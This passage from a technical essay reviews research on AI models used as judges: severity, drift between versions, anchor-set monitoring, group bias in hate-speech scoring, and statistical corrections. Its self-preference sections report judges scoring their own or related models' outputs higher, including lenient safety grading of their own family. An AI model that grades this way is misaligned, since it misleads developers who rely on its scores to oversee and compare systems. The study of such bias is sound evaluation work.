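Mistral-Small 3.2's scores separated proposals less well than its predecessor's. It gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, so choosing the top 30% would mostly mean breaking ties. Its average score also rose, and a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the new version was more lenient. The explanations didn't reveal the problem, because the model wrote a different one for each proposal and rarely repeated phrases. When Zhang and Yang separately asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. This means it could still tell the proposals apart, but its scores no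 longer reflected the difference.

This failure depended on the prompt and the task. Paraphrasing the rubric restored part of the spread in scores, but the spread was still at least 42% below the old version's. When the same model scored computer code, the most common score made up only 31% of its scores. A new judge that passes a check on one task may therefore still fail on another.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether a difference in subject knowledge explained the gap between versions. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, which barely changed the gap. Irrelevant facts in the same format reduced it at least as much, so the format probably mattered more than the information.

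Their attempts at global recalibration mostly failed. A linear formula based on 24 anchors overcorrected Qwen and increased Gemma's average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so they contained almost no information about the rest of the scale. With 40 or more proposals from the wider set, the formula typically removed about three quarters of Qwen's average gap. But even a formula fitted to the whole set reduced the spread of the individual gaps by less than 8%. For Qwen, most of that spread is probably noise, since the gaps changed a lot when the models rescored the proposals. For Gemma, the gaps were stable, so the formula missed real changes.

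Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. The developer has both versions score a set of anchors several times and asks three questions in order:

1. Does one score account for more than half of the results, or does the new judge barely separate good anchors from flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings agree with its own repeats? If so, rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
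3. Do the versions disagree about which outputs pass the cut-off in more than 10% of cases? If so, calibrate.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried the check on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42. They concluded that both pairs needed calibration. They confirmed this for the GPT models on 220 more proposals, where calibration cut disagreement about which proposals passed from 33% to 19%.

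The second question seems too strict, however. All three open-weight pairs and the GPT pair fail it, even though Zhang and Yang treat the Qwen and GPT pairs as changes of origin. Real version changes seem to mix a shift in level with some reordering, so it is more useful to ask how much the order has changed and whether that affects the outputs near the cut-off.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

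When an upgrade is planned, the developer can compare the two versions of the judge. After an unannounced change, the developer sees only that a product's scores have fallen, and either the product or the judge could be responsible.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates changes in the judge from changes in the product with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals between the product's new outputs. Because the anchors and their human scores stay the same even if the product gets worse, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the human ones.

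Li's method for deciding when the gap has moved works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each anchor that the gap has moved from its original level. It raises an alarm if it reaches 100 units. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100. With five criteria and two directions (stricter or more lenient), there are ten such series, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the developer looks. A common alternative repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores after every new observation. It gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on data with no change, because every test is another chance to be wrong.

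A second monitor tracks the product's own scores. If only the product alarm goes off, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a waiting period after the product alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the product alarm first.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot replies, with real scores from Gemini models. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, and one rescored after every five replies, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 replies. With 50 anchors, and one rescored after every twenty replies, it detected the change in only four runs. In another test, Li told the judge to score more strictly. With a waiting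 period of 300 replies, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, half of which also included a real decline in the product.

Having too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than a missed alarm. In a test with a larger artificial shift, the monitor with the smaller set of anchors attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

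The method has limits. If people's standards change, the old human scores stop being a good reference. The monitor pools all topics, so it could easily miss a judge that changes on only one. If the judge and the product change together, the verdict is "judge", and the developer has to examine the product separately. Because the monitor tracks average gaps, it would also miss a change in rank order that leaves the averages unchanged, as in the invented example.

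Sunkavalli found that a much smaller set can be enough for a planned upgrade. When both versions scored the same 20 essays, comparing their scores detected four of the five shifts in at least 86% of simulated trials. This comparison doesn't need human scores, because each essay serves as its own control. The shift it detected less reliably was in Claude Opus, whose scores had fallen by only 19 points. In the five pairs, the difference between versions had a standard deviation across essays of 47 to 104 points. Even at 47, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 points, so a shift of 19 is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls below 5, and the test detected the shift in 99% of simulated trials.

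The developer needs human scores to put both versions on one scale. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked one year's students and Sonnet 4.6 marked equally good students the next year, the students' average score would seem to fall by 133 points. Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed this false drop on average, although a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points either way.

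### A safety score that falls after a judge upgrade

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 1,000 attacks and again counts a harm score of 4 or 5 (the worst) as a successful attack. Last year's chatbot had an attack success rate of 12% under the old judge. This year's chatbot has a rate of 6% under a new judge. The lower rate doesn't by itself show that the new chatbot is safer, because the judge changed too.

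The developer should first have the new judge score last year's saved replies and, if the old judge is still available, have it score this year's.

| | Last year's chatbot | This year's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 12% | 11% |
| New judge | 7% | 6% |

The improvement is one percentage point when measured with either judge, and the other five points come from the change of judge. If the old judge had been unavailable, the bottom row alone would have shown most of the problem.

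The table can't show which judge is right. The old one may have raised false alarms that the new one avoids, in which case 6% is more accurate than last year's 12%. To find out, the developer needs replies that people have scored for harm. Suppose 40 of these are severely harmful, and the old judge flags 38 of them while the new judge flags only 22. The new judge is then missing real attacks, and what the developer should do depends on the scores it gives to the 16 replies that only the old judge caught.

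If the 16 replies get 3s while harmless replies get 1s and 2s, the developer can lower the cut-off to 3. If harmless replies get 3s as well, the new judge has lost resolution at this part of the scale, and no cut-off will separate the two groups. The 16 might instead be mostly about one subject, such as fraud, and get 1s, while the judge still scores weapons instructions correctly. The order of the replies has then changed, and a cut-off low enough to catch the fraud would also flag harmless replies. The developer would have to go back to the old judge or have people score the fraud replies.

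## Different treatment of different groups

The new judge in the last example might miss fraud while scoring weapons instructions correctly. Its average score could look fine even though its fraud scores are badly wrong. This is differential rater functioning, because the judge's general severity doesn't predict how it treats one subgroup of outputs.

In an exam, the subgroups are usually groups of examinees, such as men and women. For an AI judge, a subgroup can consist of texts by or about certain people, texts in one language or dialect, or the outputs of one family of models.

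### One extra term in the equation

The interaction term for a judge and a group goes at the end of the many-facet Rasch equation:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ − γ

When γ (gamma) is zero, the judge's general severity, α, fully describes how it treats the group. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a certain kind of reply a 3 or a 4 for harm. If its γ for Swahili is 0.5, the chance that a Swahili reply of this kind gets the 4 rather than the 3 is 38%.

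The software estimates γ after α, so γ measures a departure from the judge's own average. In the invented example, Judge B matched the panel on English replies but scored Swahili replies one point lower. If we ignore the floor of the scale, Judge B's average is half a point below the panel's. Judged by γ alone, it would therefore look half a point too harsh with Swahili and half a point too lenient with English, even though its English scores match the panel's. To see how a judge treats one group, the analyst has to add γ to α.

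Centrality can be mistaken for this effect. The judge that reports 3 + 0.4 × (true score − 3) applies the same rule to every reply. But if the English replies have an average true harm score of 1.5 and the Swahili replies 3.5, the judge scores the English replies 0.9 points too high on average and the Swahili replies 0.3 points too low, so it seems lenient with Swahili. Comparing only replies with the same true score avoids this mistake.

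### Nine judges of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the method to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions range from whether the comment is respectful to whether it calls for killing many people from a group, and a higher score always means more hateful. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values from the human ratings to put the models' results on the human scale.

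On this scale, a rater with a higher α gives lower hate scores, so α is easiest to read as a threshold for flagging. All nine judges had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. Their thresholds ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. That gap makes Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers about three times GPT-5.4's.

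Across a wider set of 33 models, those with greater general capability tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of .52) and so to flag less. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that this could reflect changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models or better judgement, but the correlation alone can't show which.

These judges would have passed an ordinary agreement check, because their weighted kappa with the median human answer averaged .70 or more on all ten questions.

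The judges' thresholds also varied from question to question. Of the 90 judge-question pairings, 30 differed significantly from what the judge's overall threshold predicted. All nine judges were more likely than expected to classify a comment as hate speech. They were generally less likely than expected to classify it as dehumanising people, calling for violence or calling for mass killing.

Two comments illustrate the pattern. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine judges did. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and judges called it violent, but 75% of people and only one judge also called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models interpret the grave questions, such as those about dehumanisation and genocide, literally but apply the label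 "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad use of the label.

### Which group the comment attacks

To test for group differences, Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments where at least three quarters of the human raters agreed on which group the comment was about. Of the 126 pairings of 14 groups with nine judges, 82 were significant.

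| Comments about | Compared with each judge's own average |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine judges flagged more readily |
| Jews | Most judges flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Judges generally flagged less readily |
| Black people | More capable judges generally flagged less readily, less capable ones more readily |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant differences.

Sachdeva and Boudol don't state the significance level behind their counts, but even at the 10% level, chance alone would produce only about 9 of the 90 question results and 13 of the 126 group results. The larger share of significant results for groups doesn't show that groups matter more than questions, because the question test used only 70 comments. With thousands of comments, even a small difference can be significant.

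The result for gay people is also easy to misread, because a judge can flag comments about them less readily than other comments but still more readily than a median person who treats all groups alike. This happens, for example, if the judge's overall threshold is 0.5 logits below the median person's and its γ for comments about gay people is 0.2.

People, not chatbots, wrote the comments, and most were in English, so the same groups could fare differently when a judge scores model outputs.

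### The order of the questions, and answers out of order

A "group" can also be a condition of the prompt, such as the order of the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the questionnaire so that it began with genocide and ended with sentiment, then estimated each judge's threshold again. Most judges flagged less readily in the reversed order, but the change was significant only for the four least capable judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5). For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by almost half. Asking each question in a separate call, which removes the order, moved six judges' thresholds by less than 0.2 logits but lowered MiniMax's by 0.63.

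The judges also used some answer options inconsistently. On a working scale, each successive answer requires a more hateful comment, so the thresholds (τ) rise from "disagree" to "strongly agree". If the threshold for "strongly agree" is below the one for "agree", "agree" is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the AI judges alone, the thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, but had no overall order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

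This problem was hard to detect from agreement between the judges. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters on which 1 is perfect, was .72 for dehumanisation and .76 for violence, both higher than among people. The judges agreed less than people did only for genocide (.55 against .64). The questions may be partly at fault, since the collection already reduces its human ratings on all three to yes or no. A developer could likewise reduce the top levels of a harm scale to yes or no.

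### A judge and its own family

Many studies report self-preference, in which a judge favours its own outputs or those of related models. The simplest measure is how much higher a judge scores its own outputs than other models' outputs. But the judge's outputs may really be better or worse, so the analyst needs to compare this gap with the gap in other raters' scores. The following invented example uses quality scores out of 10.

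| | Model A's replies | Model B's replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Judge A | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge B | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Judge B scores its own model's replies 1 point below Model A's, whereas people score them 2 points below, so Judge B favours its own family by 1 point. This bias is hidden because Judge B also takes a point off every reply, which makes its score for its own model's replies match the score people give.

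Self-preference is therefore an interaction between judge and model family. The judges' gaps differ by 3 − 1 = 2 points, which shows that the families matter, but without the human row it is unclear which judge is responsible. For example, Judge A could be favouring Model A by 2 points while Judge B is neutral.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, build this comparison into the evaluation itself. Their regression model places each score on a continuous scale:

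position = overall average + grader + model + (grader and model together)

Cut-points divide the scale into the scores that graders give. The "grader" term measures severity, the "model" term measures quality, and the last term measures self-preference. The same analysis can therefore estimate which model is better and whether a judge is biased towards it.

The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term. In the paper's example, two AI graders each seem to favour the model from their own family, but the ranges partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say a firmer conclusion would need more data. They mainly compare two of the combined terms at a time. Using all four, as in the table above, is safer. The software can divide a score between the separate and combined terms in more than one way, but the difference between the two gaps is the same for every division.

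These examples and those in the 2026 conference version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, all use simulated data, so they show how to look for self-preference but not how common it is.

Studies of real judges often find that they favor their own answers, though not in every model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Qwen, much like Judge B in the table, put its own answer first less than 1% of the time but still ranked it higher than the other judges did.

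Self-preference, like centrality, seems to depend on the task as well as the model. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models judged the outputs of smaller ones. Compared with the other judges, Gemma raised its own family's win rate by 3.8 points and Llama raised its family's by 2.6, while Qwen lowered its family's by 2.8. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that Qwen-based models favoured related models in 9 of 12 pairings.

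Safety testing provides some evidence too. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Three of the seven, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, also formed the panel of judges. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that the judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family.

Despite this leniency, GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of the seven, at 58%. But even modest leniency can turn a fail into a pass near the cut-off. The benchmark scores replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (worst) and fails those at 1.7 or above, and about 33 of GPT-5.4's replies scored between 1.5 and 2.0. If one of three judges scores a reply one point lower and the panel averages the scores, a 2.0 becomes a 1.67 and passes.

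Judges may also undervalue human work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports tests by the research group Epoch AI in which models preferred their own output to better human work. This may be a preference for AI output in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI–AI bias*, had older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products, between academic papers and between films. The models tended to choose options described by a language model over those described by a person. A judge from another company might therefore share the preference, in which case adding one to the panel wouldn't remove it.

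### Recognising the author, or being told

Developers often try to prevent self-preference by hiding which model wrote each output. In the medical study, this removed only about 8% of the bias. The rest seems to come from something in the answers themselves. This could have several causes, including a judge's familiarity with its own wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a test of this explanation that records the probability each judge assigns to the words of a reply and checks whether family preference changes after controlling for it.

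A judge may also share the author's beliefs. A model that thinks a treatment is correct will recommend it and then mark that recommendation as correct. In safety testing, a model that doesn't treat a kind of reply as a problem could both produce it and pass it, and hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge sets of story elements that none of them had written, so none could recognise its own prose. Ten models each chose 20 elements, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple program to identify which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

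Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. Chae and colleagues then fitted a model that accounted for each judge's severity and the quality of each set. The average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and disappeared without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent scale points for every criterion.

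Range restriction could explain why two judges made such a difference. Suppose a judge gives every set a 6, and other judges give its own sets low scores. The model predicts that the judge will also score those sets low, so its 6s for them look like favouritism, even though it treats every set the same way.

In another version of the analysis, which kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them, the average was again indistinguishable from zero. But individual judges varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points, so some may favour their own sets while others mark them down.

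Chae and colleagues also tested whether telling judges who made a set changes their scores. They paired each judge's own sets with sets from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They presented each set both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their scores without a label, six of them scored sets higher under the "own" label and lower under the "other" label.

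The effect was smaller and more mixed for 90 full research proposals. The "own" label raised their overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and their novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered their feasibility scores by 0.12.

The two studies are compatible because the medical judges could still respond to the content and style of whole answers without labels, whereas the judges in Chae and colleagues' study had only a choice of story elements to go on. Developers should still hide authorship, since a label alone can change a score, but the medical results suggest that much of the preference will remain.

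### Dialects and languages

Evidence on dialect comes mostly from reward models, which learn to predict which replies people prefer and supply the scores for reinforcement learning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in mainstream American English and African American English. The models matched human preferences 4% less often on the African American English versions and often gave them lower scores.

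The favoured dialect can change with the task, however. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also scored the same content in both dialects. Eight of the ten reward models had a significant average gap, but every one of them favoured different dialects on different tasks. A single γ for each judge and dialect would average these opposite effects and could come out near zero. The analyst needs a separate term for each combination of judge, dialect and task.

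Further training doesn't necessarily remove the gap. One developer's reward model based on Llama 8B favoured standard English by 0.41 points, but a version based on the instruction-tuned Llama favoured African American English by 0.19 points. Low scores for dialect words don't explain the penalty, because words and word fragments that appeared only in the dialect versions scored higher than those that appeared only in the standard ones.

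The evidence on languages is thinner. Sunkavalli's audit covered Portuguese and English essays, but the essays, rubrics and human markers all differed, so it can't isolate the effect of language. A brief search found no study that compares a safety judge's scores for the same replies in several languages. Judge B's leniency with Swahili is therefore a plausible but undocumented risk.

### When the reference raters are biased

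Every γ on a human scale measures how a judge differs from the people who set the scale, and those people may be the ones who treat a group unfairly. Suppose human raters overlook some hostility towards Muslims, so that the scale places comments about Muslims 0.5 logits too low in hatefulness. An unbiased judge will then flag these comments more readily than the scale predicts and get a γ of −0.5, while a judge that copies the raters' bias will get a γ of zero.

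This makes the result for Muslims in the hate-speech study ambiguous. The nine judges may be oversensitive for some shared reason, such as similar safety training, or they may be detecting hostility that the human raters missed. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier research in which people rated comments about their own group differently, so the human scale could depend on who rated the comments.

The objection is weaker when the judges disagree. An error in the human scale shifts γ for all nine judges by the same amount, so it cancels when we compare them. Some judges flagged comments about Black people more readily than their own average and others less readily, so they can't all be right, whatever the human raters did.

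Human raters can also be biased about authorship. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and several language models chose which of two texts better captured a style. Both groups were strongly influenced by who they thought had written each text. If a test of self-preference uses human scores as the reference, the raters shouldn't know which texts came from AI.

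One answer to the objection is to use experts as the reference. In CAREBench, a clinical psychologist judged replies about mental health and emotional dependency, and 30 parents judged most other subjects. But experts are scarce, and knowing a subject doesn't guarantee that they treat every group equally. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had only one psychologist, so they couldn't measure agreement on the replies that psychologist judged. When a second parent rated the replies to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of only .53. With a reference this noisy, detecting a small group difference would take many more replies.

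Tests with matched texts don't need a human scale. The experimenter changes only the group, for example by replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" or rewriting a reply in another dialect, and checks whether the judge's score changes. Chae and colleagues' labels give the best-controlled comparison because the content under each label was identical.

Other changes are harder to isolate. A Swahili translation of dangerous instructions may be less clear than the English original and therefore less harmful, so a lower score could be correct. A threat against a group that has recently suffered attacks may be more serious than the same words about another group. The test therefore still relies on human judgement about whether two versions deserve the same score. Even when the versions match perfectly, different scores show that the judge is inconsistent but not which score is wrong.

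The third answer, purified anchor items, comes from educational testing. Testers use it to find questions that are unfair to one group of students when they have no outside measure of ability. Applied to judges, it has four steps:

1. Use all the questions in the rubric to place the judge and the human raters on one scale.
2. Find the questions on which the judge and the people differ more for one group than for the others.
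3. Remove those questions from the anchor set and estimate the scale again.
4. Repeat until the anchor set stops changing, then use it to test the questions that were removed.

The same idea could help interpret the hate-speech results. All nine judges were unusually ready to answer yes to the general question about hate speech, which lowers their average thresholds and makes them look more reluctant to answer yes to the other questions. Refitting the scale without that question would show how much of their reluctance about violence and genocide remains.

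Purification works only if most of the questions are fair. Suppose people underrate hostility towards Muslims by 1 logit on two questions out of ten. Those two stand out against the other eight, and purification removes them. If people underrate it by 0.5 logits on all ten, no question stands out, and purification keeps them all. The people's bias then stays in the scale, so an unbiased judge still looks oversensitive.

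## What the models can correct, and what they cannot see

Purification fails when every question has the same bias. Other statistical corrections for rater effects have a similar limit, because they also work by comparing scores with one another.

To correct scores, an analyst has to detect an effect, estimate its size and remove it. A method can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, if a judge's residuals on different criteria correlate at .3, the judge may well have halo, but the analyst can't work out from the correlation how many points to take off a particular honesty score. The standard many-facet Rasch model completes all three steps only for severity.

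| Effect | Standard Rasch model | Extended Rasch model | Generalizability theory | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Detects, estimates and removes it, relative to the other raters | Not needed | Estimates how much severity varies between raters | Outputs that link the raters, plus trusted scores to fix the zero point |
| Halo | Can detect it through correlated residuals | Can identify raters who merge criteria, but doesn't recover their missing criterion scores | Mixes it with other disagreement in the rater-by-output component | Several raters and several criteria, preferably of different difficulty |
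| Centrality | Can detect it when residuals fall as expected scores rise | Estimates how far apart each rater's thresholds are and adjusts for it | Has no separate component for it | Outputs at every level of the scale, including the ends |
| Drift | Misses it if two versions of a judge count as one rater | Estimates and removes a change in level by giving each version or occasion its own severity | Estimates how much scores vary between occasions | The same outputs scored by both versions, or an anchor set |
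| Differential rater functioning | Can detect it through each group's average residual | Estimates and removes it with a γ for each judge and group, if the reference scores are fair | Estimates how much raters differ in their treatment of groups | Many outputs from each group with trusted scores, or matched texts |

Generalizability theory never corrects an individual score.

### A diagnosis without a correction

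Some methods stop at detection by design. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether seven judges gave consistent scores when trivial details of the prompt changed. They added typing errors, inserted line breaks or replaced a few words with synonyms. They then fitted a graded-response model, a relative of the Rasch model, to each judge's scores:

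P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

As before, θ is the quality of the output. The threshold bₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more has a 50% chance, and a is how sharply that chance rises with quality. Each version of the prompt has its own a and bₖ, but each output's θ is the same across versions.

A judge passed if it met two standards. The spread of quality among outputs with the same score had to vary by no more than 10% across the prompts, and at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates had to come from real differences rather than estimation error. No judge passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of the four criteria for news summaries, but none of the seven judges met the 10% standard on any criterion for images. More detailed instructions sometimes helped. GPT-4o's variation on the naturalness of dialogue fell from 28% to 10%, and to 1% when it also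 reasoned step by step. But for GPT-4o mini, adding step-by-step reasoning raised the variation from 21% to 47%.

Choi and colleagues also compared the judges' quality estimates with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimates rose steadily with the human score, so rescaling could bring the two closer. But for the quality of edited images, some judges' estimates fell or levelled off as the human score rose. Rescaling that keeps the judge's order can't fix that, and the judge may be measuring something else.

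### The case for correction

The argument for correcting scores has four premises:

1. Each judge's error is additive, meaning that it is the same size on every output.
2. The error is stable, so an estimate from one set of outputs also applies to the next.
3. The data link the raters well enough to estimate the error.
4. The raters do not all share the error.

If the judges' errors are additive, stable and estimable, subtracting them puts all the judges on one scale. That scale matches real quality only if the judges share no errors.

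### Are the errors additive?

After the pre-registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli derived each judge's corrections from 100 essays with human scores and applied them to 400 other essays, repeating this for 200 random splits of the data. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over the twelve judges, and the results of a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 for Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. A wrongly failed essay passes by the human score but fails by the judge's.

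| Correction | Error, in points | Wrongly failed (Nova Lite) | Wrongly passed (Nova Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

A mean offset adds the same number of points to all of a judge's scores, which is the right correction if the error is additive. Ten human-scored essays were enough to reduce the error to 167 points, but most of the error remained. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than that on average, and the corrected ones only somewhat better.

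Linear equating can also stretch or shrink the judge's scores. Equipercentile mapping is even more flexible because it matches percentiles. For example, if 500 is higher than 30% of a judge's scores, it becomes the score that is higher than 30% of the human scores. A simple calculation predicts almost the same poor result for this method even with unlimited data, although Sunkavalli attributes the result to overfitting. The mapping gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores. When two sets of scores have the same mean and standard deviation (SD) and correlate at r, the root-mean-square difference between them is SD × √(2(1 − r)). The judges' correlations with the human scores averaged .515, which gives a difference of 177 points.

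The best straight line has an error of SD × √(1 − r²), or 154 points, so linear equating did about as well as any straight-line correction could. To do better, a judge would have to rank the essays more like the human markers did, although some of the remaining error comes from the human scores. The best line has a lower error because it pulls scores towards the average, which can cause the same problems as centrality when a cut-off is near the end of the scale.

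Correction greatly reduced errors at the pass mark, but 26% of all essays were still on the wrong side. Nearly all of Nova Lite's errors had been wrong fails, but after correction most were wrong passes. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make such decisions alone, even after calibration. A trained person can do much better on some material. On one set of English essays, measured against a second person's marks, the first person wrongly failed 4% of all essays, while the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

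Correction matters less when a developer only wants to pick the judge that agrees best with people. Sunkavalli corrected for each judge's severity and ranked the judges again by weighted kappa. Some neighbouring judges swapped places, but the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The test could detect only differences in kappa above about .11, so smaller real changes are possible.

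### Are they stable?

An offset estimated on one sample also has to hold for the outputs it is used to correct. Sunkavalli expressed each judge's severity in standard deviations of the human scores and compared the Portuguese essays with the English ones. The shifts in severity ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. Language, rubric and type of essay all differed, so any of them could be responsible. But changing only the rubric had almost as large an effect. When the judges gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, the shifts ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. Setting the sampling temperature to zero had little effect, moving no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

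*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, but one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental-health support.

A rater's severity can even differ between criteria for the same essays. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, fitted the model to scores that ten AI raters and two people gave to 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. Positive severity means a harsher rater. DeepSeek V3's severity was −0.30 logits for task completion but +0.54 for language use, so a single correction would be wrong for both criteria.

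A rater's estimated severity also depends on which other raters are in the panel, because Jiao and colleagues set the average severity to zero. For overall scores, they put Gemini 2.0 at +1.25 and ChatGPT 3.5 at −0.37, and treated anything more than 0.3 from zero as notable. Without Gemini 2.0, the other eleven raters would each have moved up by about 0.11. ChatGPT 3.5 would then have been at −0.26 and no longer notably lenient, even though its scores were the same. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), warns against ranking the models from such a small sample.

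Both findings suggest that a developer should estimate severity separately for each rubric and criterion, using trusted human scores as the zero point. This is practical because the audit needed few essays to estimate a mean offset.

### Do the data link the raters?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish show that correcting for rater effects can change a ranking, and that linking the data can be hard. The news summaries in their study came from 19 sources, including people and models with different training. T5 was the best model by raw average. They then fitted an extended Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater, to adjust for centrality as well as severity. After this adjustment, two language models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and even the human-written summaries.

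But the new ranking is weak evidence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not fit one model to all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate model for each. Each model has its own zero point, and the paper doesn't describe a step that links them. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a rater's constant severity should largely cancel out when the sources' raw averages are compared. The change in ranking could therefore reflect differences between the 19 scales as well as the removal of rater effects. The paper presents its results as a proof of concept.

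An evaluation with only one judge and one prompt has no other rater to link to. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that some common reliability statistics can seem to solve this problem. Zhu constructed short science answers with known correct verdicts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a list of ten points. The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

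Zhu then calculated KR-20, a measure of internal consistency that is high when answers that satisfy one point on the list tend to satisfy the others. It was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones, so a value of .52 is not evidence of a poor judge here. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

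The version of the index of dependability for pass-or-fail decisions has a similar problem. The judge made the right decision on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the pass mark, while the index ranged from .52 to .74. For the correct verdicts, which contain no errors, it ranged from .54 to .68.

These findings weaken the 70% standard that Choi and colleagues use. They take a lower value to mean that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but Zhu points out that the value also depends on how much the outputs differ. Choi and colleagues' results fit this objection. All seven judges scored between .34 and .53 on one yes-or-no criterion, whether a line of dialogue was understandable. When every judge fails on the same criterion, the cause may be the scale or the outputs.

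Known answers are much more informative. They showed that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite.

### Removing severity without estimating it

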